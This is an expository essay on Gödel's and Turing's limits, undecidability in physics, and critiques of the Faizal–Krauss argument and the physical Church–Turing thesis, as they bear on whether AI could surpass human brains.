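# Whether human brain activity can be fully described in a finite formal system, and what follows for AI surpassing humans

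## What would it mean to describe a brain in a finite formal system?

Whether a finite formal system can fully describe the activity of a human brain is a question of logic, physics and the philosophy of mind. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a proof that no consistent list of axioms of a certain kind can settle every question of arithmetic. Five years later the mathematician Alan Turing defined exactly what a step-by-step procedure can compute, and found problems that no such procedure solves. Some philosophers and physicists have since drawn conclusions about people from these limits. They reason that if a human brain does something no computation can reproduce, then artificial intelligence (AI), which consists of programs running on computers, will always lack at least one thing that humans have. Many logicians reject this inference.

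Much of the dispute depends on what "formal system" and "fully described" mean. Logicians define "formal system" exactly, but "fully described" has at least four meanings, and an argument that holds for one can easily be mistaken for an argument about another.

### Formal systems and Turing machines

A formal system has a language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving further sentences, called theorems. A computer program must be able to list the axioms and check each use of a rule, so checking a proof takes no insight. For example, if next(x) is the number after x, two axioms could be x + 0 = x and x + next(y) = next(x + y). These turn next(0) + next(0) into next(next(0) + 0), and then into next(next(0)), which proves that 1 + 1 = 2. With a few more axioms about next, two for multiplication, and the principle of mathematical induction, this becomes Peano arithmetic, the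 standard formal system for the whole numbers. A formal system is finite in the sense that a finite text specifies it, even if it has infinitely many axioms. Peano arithmetic has a separate induction axiom for every property its language can express, but a short program can recognise them all.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, sound if it proves only truths, and complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. A sentence is undecidable in a system if the system can neither prove nor refute it. Euclid's parallel postulate is the classic example. Geometers can neither prove nor refute it from his other axioms, and they have worked out consistent geometries with it and without it.

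In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) compared "a man in the process of computing a real number" to a machine with a finite number of internal conditions. The machine scans an unlimited tape, its equivalent of paper, one square at a time. For each combination of condition and scanned symbol, a finite table specifies whether the machine prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. Turing's first example has a table of four lines: print 0 and move right; move right again; print 1 and move right; move right again and return to the first line. This machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end, on every other square.

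A function is computable if some Turing machine, given unlimited time and memory, can produce its value for every input. Squaring is computable. In an example from the logician Solomon Feferman's *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, the machine starts on a row of n strokes and stops at the end of a row of n². The digits of π are computable too. A function is uncomputable if no Turing machine can compute it. Most logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing's definition covers every procedure a person could follow mechanically. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads any other machine's table of instructions off its tape and does what that machine would do. Ordinary computers are universal machines with limited memory, so a Turing machine can compute anything that a program in a data centre can.

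An undecidable problem, unlike an undecidable sentence, is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. A single question cannot be undecidable in this way, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

### The halting problem and Gödel's theorems

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. To prove that it is undecidable, suppose some program H always answers correctly. We could then use H to build another program, q, which takes the text of any program p as its input. First q runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If H answers yes, q goes into an endless loop; if H answers no, q stops. When q is run on its own text, it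 halts if and only if it does not halt, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) report that Turing's paper contains neither the halting problem nor this proof, though textbooks usually credit him with the result. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he proved the undecidability of related problems, such as whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in a 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, since the framework is his.

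Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows from the fact that no program solves the halting problem. Programs and their runs are finite texts, which can be coded as numbers, so a formal system with enough arithmetic can express sentences such as "program p halts on input x". Suppose such a system F were both sound and complete. A program could then solve the halting problem by listing the proofs of F until it found a proof that p halts on x or a proof that p does not. The search would always end because F is complete, and the answer would always be right because F is sound. This is impossible, so no such F exists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives this derivation in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* and remarks that it doesn't need the number-coding of proofs that fills Gödel's original.

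We can also identify a particular sentence that F does not prove. *Incompleteness via the halting problem* (Avigad, 2005) connects Gödel's own construction to halting. In a version of this idea, let d be a program that takes a program p and searches the proofs in F for a proof that p never halts when run on its own text. If d finds one, it stops; otherwise it keeps searching. Let G be the sentence "d never halts when run on its own text".

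If F proved G, d would find the proof and halt. Because that run would be finite, F could also prove step by step that d halts, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, d searches forever, and G is true. G is a Gödel sentence for F, meaning a sentence constructed for F that is true but unprovable in F if F is consistent.

In its usual modern form, the first theorem is that every consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some sentence of its language undecided. Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough. The second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind, with a little more arithmetic, can prove its own consistency. The last paragraph's argument that G is true if F is consistent is simple enough to carry out within F. So if F could prove its own consistency,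 it could also prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems do not apply to every formal system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists as complete the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, Euclidean geometry, and the elementary theory of the real numbers. The theorems also do not show that some truths can never be proved. One can always add G to F as a new axiom, and the larger system then proves G in one line, though it has its own Gödel sentence. Wolchover (2026) writes in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* that true statements will always escape the axioms, which has to mean the axioms of whichever system one has picked.

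It also matters which truths a formal system cannot prove. The philosopher Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, notes that Peano arithmetic already proves every true sentence of the simplest kind, which states that some search succeeds. For example, if a program halts, a step-by-step record of its run is a proof that it halts. The simplest truths that Peano arithmetic cannot prove state that a search never succeeds.

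### Four senses of "fully described"

A full description of a brain could mean a complete theory of it: a formal system whose language covers neurons, voltages and times, and which proves every true sentence about that brain. This is a demanding standard because the theory would have to settle both sentences with a time limit, such as "this neuron fires within the next ten milliseconds", and sentences without one, such as "this brain, kept alive forever on a fixed pattern of signals, never returns to exactly the same state".

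Or she might mean a generating rule, a finite program that takes the brain's state at one moment, along with sensory input, and produces the brain's next state. If chance plays a part in the brain, the rule would give the odds of each possible next state. Such a rule only has to run and does not prove anything.

She could mean something more like a snapshot, a finite string of symbols that records the brain's exact state at one instant. Writing down such a record is a separate task from writing down a rule for how the state changes. For example, a rule might take a number between 0 and 1, double it at every step, and drop anything before the decimal point. The rule takes one line to write down, but for most starting numbers the exact state takes infinitely many digits.

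Finally, she might mean a model that people could obtain with instruments they can build, data they can collect and computers they can afford. Julius Caesar's brain may have had an exact finite state when he crossed the Rubicon, and it may have followed a finite rule, but nobody will ever recover either. An obtainable model can also exist where an exact description does not. Weather forecasters, for example, use rough models that are useful without matching the position of every molecule of air.

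People confuse the complete theory with the generating rule more often than any other pair, and a very simple program, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, shows how much they differ. Life takes place on an unlimited grid of square cells, each either live or dead. The whole rule is that at every tick, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next tick. Given any finite starting pattern, a computer can use this rule to produce as many successive generations as anyone wants. So Life has both a generating rule and an exact record of each generation.

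The Game of Life has no complete theory. Enthusiasts have found patterns in Life that behave as Turing machines, so questions about halting become questions about patterns, and no program can correctly answer, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. If a sound formal system proved every truth about Life, a program could answer that question for any pattern by listing the system's theorems until the answer appeared. Since no program can do this, every sound formal system misses some truths about Life. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025), a short self-published comment, uses the same game to make the point that a process can go on to its next state without anyone, or anything, first resolving the undecidable questions about it. The example relies on the unlimited grid. A grid of fixed size has only finitely many arrangements, so a pattern must eventually repeat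 one, and a program can determine its entire future by running it until then.

Gödel's theorem limits machines that list theorems about Life, but it doesn't limit the machine that runs Life, which prints grids rather than sentences. The two are easy to confuse because formal systems are so closely tied to machines. Feferman quotes Gödel's remark that one can define a formal system as "any mechanical procedure for producing formulas". The equivalence is exact, since for every formal system some Turing machine lists its theorems, and every machine that lists sentences yields a formal system. *Goedel and Physics*, by the physicist John Barrow (2006), draws a similar line for nature as a whole. Barrow sees no reason why incompleteness should handicap the search for the laws of nature, though he does expect it to limit what people can predict about the outcomes of those laws.

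### From physics to a limit on AI

With these distinctions in place, one can write out the argument from the nature of reality to the limits of AI as a chain:

1. Physical reality has no complete finite description.
2. So some physical processes are uncomputable.
3. The human brain uses such a process.
4. Some human capacity depends on that process.
5. AI is computation, so no AI can have that capacity.
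6. So AI cannot surpass humans in every respect.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) defend the first part of this argument in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They argue from Gödel's theorems that no algorithm could simulate the universe, and they appeal to the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose to link this claim to human minds.

Step 2 follows from step 1 only if the missing description is a generating rule, because an uncomputable process is one whose behaviour no program can reproduce. If reality lacks only a complete theory, the argument needs another premise to connect unprovable sentences with what physical things do. Step 2 also amounts to denying the physical Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a computer can simulate every physical process to any desired accuracy. (The ordinary Church–Turing thesis is a different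 claim, about procedures that a person could follow.) The strongest form of this denial is that hypercomputation is possible, meaning that a physical process could compute an uncomputable function, such as one that solves the halting problem.

Step 3 requires an uncomputable process to occur in living brain tissue, at body temperature, and to affect the signals that neurons send. If uncomputable processes occurred only inside black holes, step 2 would hold but step 3 would not follow.

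Step 4 requires the process to affect what a person can do in a way that no computation could achieve by other means. Its presence in the brain is not enough, since the brain could contain it without using it. If a program could reach the same performance by a different method, as aeroplanes fly without flapping, the capacity would be computable even though the human method was not.

Step 5 requires that strong reading of step 4. It also requires "AI" to mean programs on digital computers, so it does not cover a machine built to exploit the same uncomputable physics as the brain. Step 6 depends on the phrase "in every respect". To surpass humans in every respect is to do at least as well as the best humans at every task or capacity, so the conclusion follows if even one capacity is out of AI's reach, however unimportant that capacity is and however many others AI might take over in the meantime.

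Two other routes lead to the same conclusion without starting from physics. One begins with human mathematics and joins the chain at step 4. Lucas and Penrose argue against mechanism, the thesis that the mathematical output of an idealised human mind equals the output of some Turing machine. They claim that a human mathematician can see that the Gödel sentence of a formal system is true when the system cannot prove it. If they are right, humans have a capacity that no program has, whatever physicists conclude about the universe. Because Penrose also thinks the mind must have a physical explanation, he infers that the brain relies on physics not yet discovered. Koellner and Feferman both stress that mechanism concerns only mathematical output. If it is false, a computer might still match people at writing novels or running a company, and if it is true, the rest of thought might still not be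 mechanical.

The other argument starts from the complexity of living things. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody could obtain an adequate mathematical model of a system like the human brain, and that engineers therefore cannot build a machine with human intelligence. They take "described" to mean that someone could obtain such a model, so their argument would hold even if the brain followed computable laws. But unlike the other arguments, theirs assumes that the only way to build a machine with human abilities is to model the system that already has them.

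## Do the incompleteness theorems rule out a complete finite theory of physics?

In 1979 the physicist Stephen Hawking suggested that a complete, consistent and unified theory of physics might be ready by the end of the century. By 2002 he doubted that anyone would ever find an ultimate theory, and he mentioned Gödel's theorems as a reason, as Kiefer (2024) recounts in *Gödel’s Undecidability Theorems and the Search for a Theory of Everything*. Faizal and colleagues start from Hawking's remarks about Gödel but go much further, claiming that no purely algorithmic theory of everything is possible and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation. If they are right, the first two steps of the chain from physics to AI hold. Their paper is a short letter, which the *Journal of Holography Applications in Physics* received on 6 June 2025 and accepted eleven days later.

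### Quantum gravity as a formal system

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, breaks down at the centre of a black hole and at the big bang. Many physicists expect a theory of quantum gravity to describe what happens there. Faizal and colleagues assume that such a theory would derive space and time from something more basic. They model it as a formal system, F. Its language has symbols for quantum states, fields, curvature and causal relations, its axioms state the basic physical principles, and its rules of inference are the usual ones.

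They require four things of F. A program must be able to list its axioms. Its language must be able to express the arithmetic of whole numbers, since physicists need arithmetic to calculate things like entropies. F must also be consistent and empirically complete, meaning that it predicts every physical phenomenon, from the scale of the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, to that of the whole cosmos.

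Gödel's theorems apply to any system that meets the first three requirements, so F leaves some truths unproved and cannot prove its own consistency. Faizal and colleagues add two more limits, from the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem about truth and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's theorem about complexity. They conclude that F cannot meet the fourth requirement, because it will always leave out some physical facts. To make the theory complete, they add an "external truth predicate", which identifies truths without computing them, and suppose that nature contains one. A computer could run only the computable part of the theory, so any simulation of the universe would leave something out.

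### Unprovable sentences and black holes

This argument needs a link between the sentences F cannot prove and the physical world. Faizal and colleagues assert that Gödel sentences correspond to "empirically meaningful facts", such as the specific microstate of a black hole, which is the exact arrangement of its microscopic parts. But they give no way to translate a Gödel sentence into a statement about a black hole, and their own definition of truth makes it harder to give one. They count a sentence of F as true if it holds in the whole numbers. "7 is prime" holds in the whole numbers, but "space is more curved here than there" neither holds nor fails in them. So by this definition, the truths that Gödel's theorem shows F cannot prove are truths of arithmetic.

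An arithmetical truth can still relate to a physical object. For example, the Gödel sentence G states that the program d never halts when run on its own text. Suppose engineers perform this run on an indestructible computer. For any given number of steps, F can prove that the computer will still be running after them, by working through the steps one at a time. So F correctly predicts everything that anyone will ever see this computer do. F cannot prove that the computer will never stop, but nobody can observe that either, because it would require watching forever.

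A microstate is a different kind of fact. On the usual interpretation, a black hole's entropy counts its possible microstates, so a black hole of finite size has a finite number of them. The laws of physics alone don't normally determine which one it is in at a given moment. Kiefer cites the physicist Eugene Wigner's observation that since Newton's time physicists have separated the laws of nature from initial conditions, which the laws leave open. For example, Newton's laws alone do not imply where Mars was on 1 January 1700. Astronomers had to observe its position, but physicists don't conclude from this that Mars is non-algorithmic. If F does not prove which microstate a black hole is in, the most likely explanation is that F contains the laws but not the data needed to determine the microstate.

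### Chaitin's theorem

Chaitin's theorem concerns the complexity of a string of symbols, defined as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 7s has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a string of a million random digits almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

Faizal and colleagues rely on a false version of the theorem, which says that for every formal system F there is a constant such that F can neither prove nor refute any sentence whose complexity exceeds that constant. They infer that the "ultra-complex" statements of quantum gravity are out of reach. To see why this version is false, let n be a number with a million random digits. The sentence "n = n" is about as complex as n, because anyone can read n off it. Yet F proves it in one line from the axiom that everything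 equals itself. F can also refute "n = n + 1". Whatever the constant, a long enough random number gives a provable sentence whose complexity exceeds it.

Chaitin's theorem is about sentences of the form "the complexity of string s is greater than c". For every consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic, there is some number c for which F proves no sentence of this form, even though the sentence is true of almost all strings. Suppose F could prove such sentences however large c was. One could then write a program that lists the proofs in F until it finds a proof that some string has complexity greater than c, and then prints that string. The program consists of a fixed amount of text plus the digits of c. If c is a million, the digits add only seven characters, so for large values of c the program is much shorter than c. It would therefore print a string that F proves no program of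 that length can print. The program's run can also be verified step by step in F, so F would prove that the string's complexity is less than c, which contradicts the first proof.

So if the record of a black hole's microstate is a very long string, F may be unable to prove that no shorter record exists. F can still contain the string and use it to calculate what the black hole will do next.

### Tarski's theorem and the external truth predicate

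Tarski proved that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language. If F had a formula that applied to exactly its true sentences, one could use Gödel's number-coding to construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. The theorem allows a stronger system to define truth for a weaker one, and set theorists routinely define truth for arithmetic. The truths of arithmetic form a well-defined set, though no program can list exactly its members.

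Faizal and colleagues add a truth predicate T to F, together with axioms about T that no program can list. One of their four conditions on T conflicts with their claim that T certifies every Gödel sentence of F. The condition is that any sentence T certifies must hold in every model of F, where a model is any mathematical structure that makes F's axioms true. Gödel proved in his doctoral thesis that if a sentence holds in every model of a system like F, the system has a proof of it. Logicians call this result the completeness theorem, but it concerns the rules of inference and doesn't conflict with the incompleteness of F. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (Tachikawa, 2022) gives a short account of it. T can therefore certify only sentences that F already proves. F has no proof of its Gödel sentence, so the sentence must fail in some model, one whose "numbers" include extra members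 beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and T cannot certify it.

One could repair the definition by requiring only that the sentences T certifies be true of the ordinary whole numbers. T would then cover the Gödel sentences. But the fact that mathematicians can define a set of truths doesn't mean that anything in nature uses it. Faizal and colleagues cite undecidable problems in physics as evidence that the truth predicate is "operating within the fabric of the universe itself". They also suggest that human observers can share in it, since Penrose proposes that the brain uses the collapse of quantum states, and they attribute that collapse to the truth predicate. Their claim that people grasp truths beyond formal proof relies on the argument of Lucas and Penrose, so this part of their case is no stronger than that argument.

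*The Meta-Theory of Everything and The Retreat into Mysticism*, a blog essay from Against Professional Philosophy, complains that the paper never explains what "non-algorithmic understanding" is, how it works or how anyone has access to it. It recommends accepting that strong theories leave some questions open and continuing to build good approximations. That seems right, though the essay concedes more than necessary by allowing that black-hole microstates may be undecidable in principle.

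Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, is much friendlier. Khan has written papers with Faizal and Shabir, and they and their co-authors thank him in the paper he discusses. He asks them to state plainly that non-algorithmic understanding belongs to nature itself and that human minds are only local, limited instances of it, so that readers don't think the universe needs people to complete it. But this change makes it harder to draw a conclusion about AI. Computers are part of nature too, so we would need a further reason to think that brains share in this understanding and chips do not. Khan also writes that there are truths that "follow from the axioms" but that no computation within the theory can capture. For a system like F, the completeness theorem rules this out, because whatever follows from the axioms has a proof, and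 a program that lists proofs will eventually reach it.

### Does physics need all of arithmetic?

Gödel's theorems apply to F only because its language can express the arithmetic of whole numbers. Tarski's theory of the real numbers, which has addition, multiplication and "less than", cannot express this arithmetic even though the real numbers include the whole numbers, so the theorems do not apply to it.

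Tarski found a method for removing phrases like "there is a number x such that". For example, "there is an x such that x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to "b² is at least 4c", which doesn't contain x. By repeating such steps, a program can reduce any sentence of the theory to a comparison of particular numbers and then check it. The method also implies that any condition the language can express about a single real number is true of only finitely many separate points and intervals. The whole numbers are infinitely many separate points, so no formula of the theory defines them.

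Without whole numbers, Tarski's theory cannot use the number-coding that lets arithmetic express sentences about programs and proofs. In a scheme that Tachikawa describes, the list 3, 1, 2 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and factorising 600 recovers the list. Euclidean geometry is complete for the same reason, since coordinates turn the statements of elementary geometry into statements about real numbers.

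In *Gödel and Physics*, Barrow sees some hope that theories based on real or complex numbers may escape undecidability. He points out that physicists use a great deal of mathematics because it is convenient, and that describing nature may require only something simpler. He also notes that if the world contains only finitely many basic quantities, the theory of it could be complete. But such completeness may be of little practical use. By Barrow's figure, settling a geometrical statement of n symbols can take up to exp(exp(n)) steps. For ten symbols, that number has more than 9,500 digits.

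Tarski's result is not a very promising way for known physics to avoid incompleteness. Physicists need the sine function to describe waves. If one adds it to Tarski's theory, the whole numbers can be defined as the solutions of sin(πx) = 0, and the incompleteness theorems apply again. So it is reasonable for Faizal and colleagues to require that any theory written in the mathematics physicists now use include arithmetic.

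### Undecidable problems in physics

The problems that Faizal and colleagues cite have been proved undecidable. The proofs all have a similar structure, and the easiest to follow is about floor tiles.

Suppose a floor is to be covered with square tiles whose coloured edges may touch only where the colours match. For any Turing machine, one can design a finite set of these tiles so that each row represents the machine's tape one step after the previous row. If the machine halts, no tile fits the next row, so the tiles can cover an infinite floor if and only if the machine never halts.

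Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, turns such tiles into a quantum material, a square grid of particles whose basic states correspond to the tiles. Every mismatched pair of neighbours adds energy. A block of the material is "frustration-free" if all its interactions can reach their lowest energy at once. Here, that means tiles can fill a block of that size without a mismatch. Shiraishi chooses a Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts and the material is frustration-free at every size. But ZFC cannot prove this, because it would then prove its own consistency.

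For a block of ten by ten particles, or of any other fixed size, ordinary linear algebra gives the answer. The statement that ZFC cannot prove covers all sizes at once. Shiraishi also proves that, for particles with a given number of states, there is a cutoff size such that checking one block of that size gives the answer for every larger block. No program can calculate the cutoff from the number of states. The cutoff grows at least as fast as the busy-beaver function, which measures the longest time any halting Turing machine of a given size can run.

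The most famous result of this type concerns the spectral gap, the difference between a material's lowest energy and its next lowest. In *Undecidability of the spectral gap* (2015), Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no program can determine in every case whether the gap survives as a two-dimensional grid of particles grows without limit, even when the program is given a full description of the interactions. Each particle in these grids has a fixed number of states, and the same interactions between neighbours repeat everywhere. Kiefer stresses that the proof depends on the grid growing without limit. A material can switch between having a gap and having none at a size that is arbitrarily large and uncomputable, so tests on smaller samples can mislead. Later researchers extended the result to one-dimensional chains, but Shiraishi notes that the problem is decidable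 for frustration-free chains of two-state particles.

Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved a similar theorem in *Undecidability in quantum thermalization* (2021). No program can determine, for every one-dimensional quantum chain, whether it will settle into thermal equilibrium. This theorem also concerns a limit, the behaviour of ever longer chains over unlimited time.

Tachikawa's own theorem concerns supersymmetry, a hypothetical symmetry between the two basic classes of particle, one of which includes electrons and the other photons. A theory can have this symmetry in its laws and still "break" it in its lowest-energy state. Tachikawa considers a family of theories in two space-time dimensions. His proof uses polynomial equations with whole-number unknowns. Mathematicians had already shown how to turn any program into an equation that has a solution if and only if the program halts.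 Tachikawa turns the equation into a physical theory that breaks supersymmetry if and only if the equation has no solution. Starting from a program that searches for contradictions in ZFC, he obtains a specific theory that breaks supersymmetry if and only if ZFC is consistent. The infinity in this case is the unlimited supply of whole numbers that might solve the equation.

*Undecidability of consistency of generalized probabilistic theories* (2026) contains a related result about frameworks that, like quantum theory, assign probabilities to the outcomes of experiments. No program can determine in every case whether a proposed addition to such a framework will ever produce a negative probability. Any one experiment is easy to check, but ruling out negative probabilities requires checking experiments of every finite length.

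These theorems leave open whether the answer for a particular system is hard to find. No program can determine for every program whether it halts, but one that only prints "hello" clearly does. Faizal and colleagues overlook this when they argue that, because thermalisation is undecidable in general, every route from the smallest scales to ordinary space-time must include steps beyond any algorithm. Our universe is one system, and it may be an easy case. Similarly, Francisco Doria and Newton da Costa proved that no algorithm can always determine whether an equilibrium is stable, but Barrow notes that the undecidable cases need a very large number of competing forces and had not yet come up in a real physical problem when he wrote.

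A brain is also a single object with a limited size and lifespan, so none of these theorems implies that anything it does is uncomputable. Tachikawa does warn against dismissing undecidability just because real systems are finite. The work needed to calculate how a finite quantum system behaves grows exponentially with the number of particles, and a calculation that would outlast the universe is computable only in a philosophical sense. His warning is relevant to whether people could obtain a model of a brain, but it gives no reason to think that a brain can compute anything a Turing machine can't.

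Each of these proofs works by encoding a Turing machine in the material or theory, and the undecidability comes from the halting problem for that machine. Physical systems like these can compute whatever a computer can, but the proofs give no evidence that they can compute anything more.

### Proof and execution in the Game of Life

Redden directs his point about the Game of Life at Faizal and colleagues, and one can test it by applying their whole argument to the game.

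A horizontal row of three live cells becomes a vertical row of three in the next generation. The middle cell has two live neighbours, so it stays live. The two end cells have one each, so they die. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each, so they come to life. In the generation after that, the row is horizontal again. A formal system that has Life's rule among its axioms can prove each of these facts in a few lines.

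Let L be such a system, with arithmetic included, and suppose that L is consistent. Since Life patterns can behave as Turing machines, one could build a pattern that searches the proofs of L for a contradiction and brings a particular cell, the alarm cell, to life only if it finds one. Because L is consistent, the alarm cell stays dead forever. L cannot prove this, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. But L can prove that the alarm cell is dead in any given generation by applying the rule repeatedly, a trillion times for the trillionth generation. A computer running the pattern also calculates the cell's state correctly in every generation, and no step requires it to determine whether the search will go on forever.

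If physicists inside this Life universe discovered L, they would have a consistent theory that expresses arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, but that leaves a truth about their world unproved. If they then reasoned as Faizal and colleagues do, they would conclude that no computer could simulate their universe, even though a computer was simulating it. The same reasoning therefore cannot establish that our universe is not a simulation.

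Redden argues that a simulation would be impossible only if nature had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next, which would be hypercomputation. He is right that incompleteness alone gives no evidence of this, but his case against hypercomputation is weaker. He writes that nobody has shown such a process to be physically realisable "due to the Church-Turing thesis", but the ordinary Church–Turing thesis doesn't rule out any physical process. The Life example shows that unprovable truths are compatible with a computable rule, but not whether our universe follows one.

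Kiefer makes a mistake similar to the one Redden criticises. The physicist Max Tegmark has suggested that only computable numbers exist in nature, and Kiefer objects that this contradicts the undecidability of the spectral gap. But computability and undecidability are compatible in the Game of Life, where every generation is computable and many problems are undecidable.

### What incompleteness implies for a final theory

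Hawking's goal in 1979 was a theory that "would describe all possible observations". The physicist Steven Weinberg called a theory final if no deeper principles explain its own. Gödel's theorems rule out a consistent theory that includes arithmetic and proves every truth its language can express. A finite set of laws could meet either standard and still leave some sentences undecided.

Kiefer thinks incompleteness matters in another way. Most candidates for a final theory treat space and time as a continuum, in which a line has as many points as there are real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. In some consistent mathematical models, the continuum also contains many more numbers than usual. Kiefer concludes that people could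 determine whether a theory is final only if space-time is made of discrete units and the world has finitely many degrees of freedom. He does not think this far-fetched, and cites an estimate that the observable universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits of information.

Kiefer's conclusion is about what people can know, so a final theory might exist even if nobody could recognise it as final. Its link to Gödel's theorems is also weak. He doesn't identify any measurement whose outcome depends on the continuum hypothesis, and he accepts that only observation can settle whether space is continuous. Even if every formal system were complete, physicists could never be certain that no future experiment would contradict their theory.

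Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, compares Gödel's theorem with Penrose's 1965 theorem about gravitational collapse. Penrose proved that, under broad conditions, models of collapse in general relativity contain paths of light that end after a finite distance and cannot be extended. Romero treats this as a geometrical kind of incompleteness and a reason to look for a better theory of gravity. He sees no comparable threat to physics from Gödel's theorem. If one theory cannot prove a sentence, another can, so physicists can still write down axioms for each physical theory from which all the relevant theorems follow. Those axioms still leave some sentence unprovable, but this would be a problem for physicists only if an experiment depended on that sentence, and then they could add another axiom.

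Physicists already extend their theories when they fail. Barrow's example is the neutrino, a very light particle that some early unified theories required to have no mass. Experiments showed that neutrinos do have mass, and theorists could respond by extending the theory. Barrow would see a parallel with Gödel only if no extension could accommodate the experimental results. He also quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who hoped that physics would turn out to be inexhaustible, as Gödel had shown mathematics to be. That may be so, but Dyson did not claim to derive it from the theorem. Barrow considers the comparison misleading because mathematicians choose their axioms and work out the consequences, whereas physicists can observe some of the consequences and are trying to find the axioms.

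## Could a physical process be uncomputable?

Gödel's and Turing's theorems leave open whether there is any physical process that a computer cannot reproduce. Step 2 of the chain from physics to AI requires at least one such process. Since the 1960s, several mathematicians and physicists have tried to describe one. If any of their proposals is correct, the physical Church–Turing thesis is false.

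### The original thesis and the physical thesis

The original Church–Turing thesis is about what people can calculate by rote. When Turing wrote his 1936 paper, a "computer" was a clerk who did such calculations, and he argued that a machine could do whatever the clerk could. The philosophers Copeland and Shagrir (2019) list his assumptions in *The Church-Turing Thesis*. A clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at once, change only one symbol per step, shift attention only a limited distance across the paper, and be in only finitely many states of mind. The clerk's next action depends only on the symbols in view and the current state of mind. Under these assumptions, a Turing machine can copy every step. Logicians also trust the thesis because several very different definitions of computability from the 1930s cover exactly the same functions, and because nobody has found a counterexample.

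These arguments don't apply to waves or black holes, or even to every machine. Turing's student Robin Gandy pointed out that a machine with many parts working in parallel could print any number of symbols at once, which no clerk can do. He proved that any machine satisfying four general physical principles can compute only what a Turing machine can. But in *Physical Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir ask whether his principles cover every possible physical machine.

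The original thesis could also hold even if the physical one failed. *SAD Computers and Two Versions of the Church–Turing Thesis* (Button, 2009) concludes that machines that exploit unusual space-times to solve the halting problem would not affect the original thesis, since a clerk with pencil and paper could not do what they do. For a similar reason, *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini, 2007) criticises philosophers who cite the thesis as evidence that the mind is a computer. The thesis implies that computers can do whatever people do by rote, but it leaves open whether all thinking is done by rote.

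### Deutsch's principle and its variants

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch turned the thesis into a claim about nature. He proposed that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every physical system that could exist with finite resources. Such a computer changes only a finite part of itself at each step, following a rule that a finite text can specify. A simulation is perfect if no experiment could distinguish the computer's outputs from those of the system, even statistically.

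Turing machines do not meet this standard in classical physics. A classical particle can be at any point on a continuous line, and there are more such points than there are finite inputs to a Turing machine. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer, which operates on quantum states, and argued that it could perfectly simulate any real system with finitely many independent quantum states. It can do some tasks faster than an ordinary computer, but the functions of whole numbers that it can compute are exactly those that a Turing machine can compute. So a quantum computer cannot solve the halting problem either. (Landgrebe and Smith deny, in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), that Deutsch's principle counts against their own argument about AI.)

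Most later versions ask only for a good approximation. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish three of them:

- The modest thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing system computes.
- The bold thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy, whether or not the system computes anything. This is what "the physical Church–Turing thesis" normally means.
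- The super-bold thesis is that a program can also answer every question about a system's behaviour, including questions about its whole future, such as whether the solar system will always be stable.

The super-bold thesis implies the bold one, which implies the modest one. The Game of Life on an unlimited grid has a computable rule but raises undecidable questions, so it would violate only the super-bold thesis. The undecidable problems about materials and quantum fields are likewise a problem only for that thesis.

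The words "to any specified accuracy" matter in the bold thesis. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, notes that if physical quantities vary continuously, most of their values are uncomputable numbers, which no one can write on a Turing machine's tape. On a strict reading, even adding two such quantities is then uncomputable. Copeland and Shagrir reply that approximation removes the problem. To find x + y to six decimal places, a program needs only the first eight or so decimal places of x and y, even if no program could generate the rest.

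Step 2 contradicts the bold thesis. Piccinini defends the modest thesis, and he requires a counterexample to it to meet a condition closer to step 4. A finite observer must be able to use the process to obtain the values of the function they want, and he argues that no proposed counterexample has been shown to allow this.

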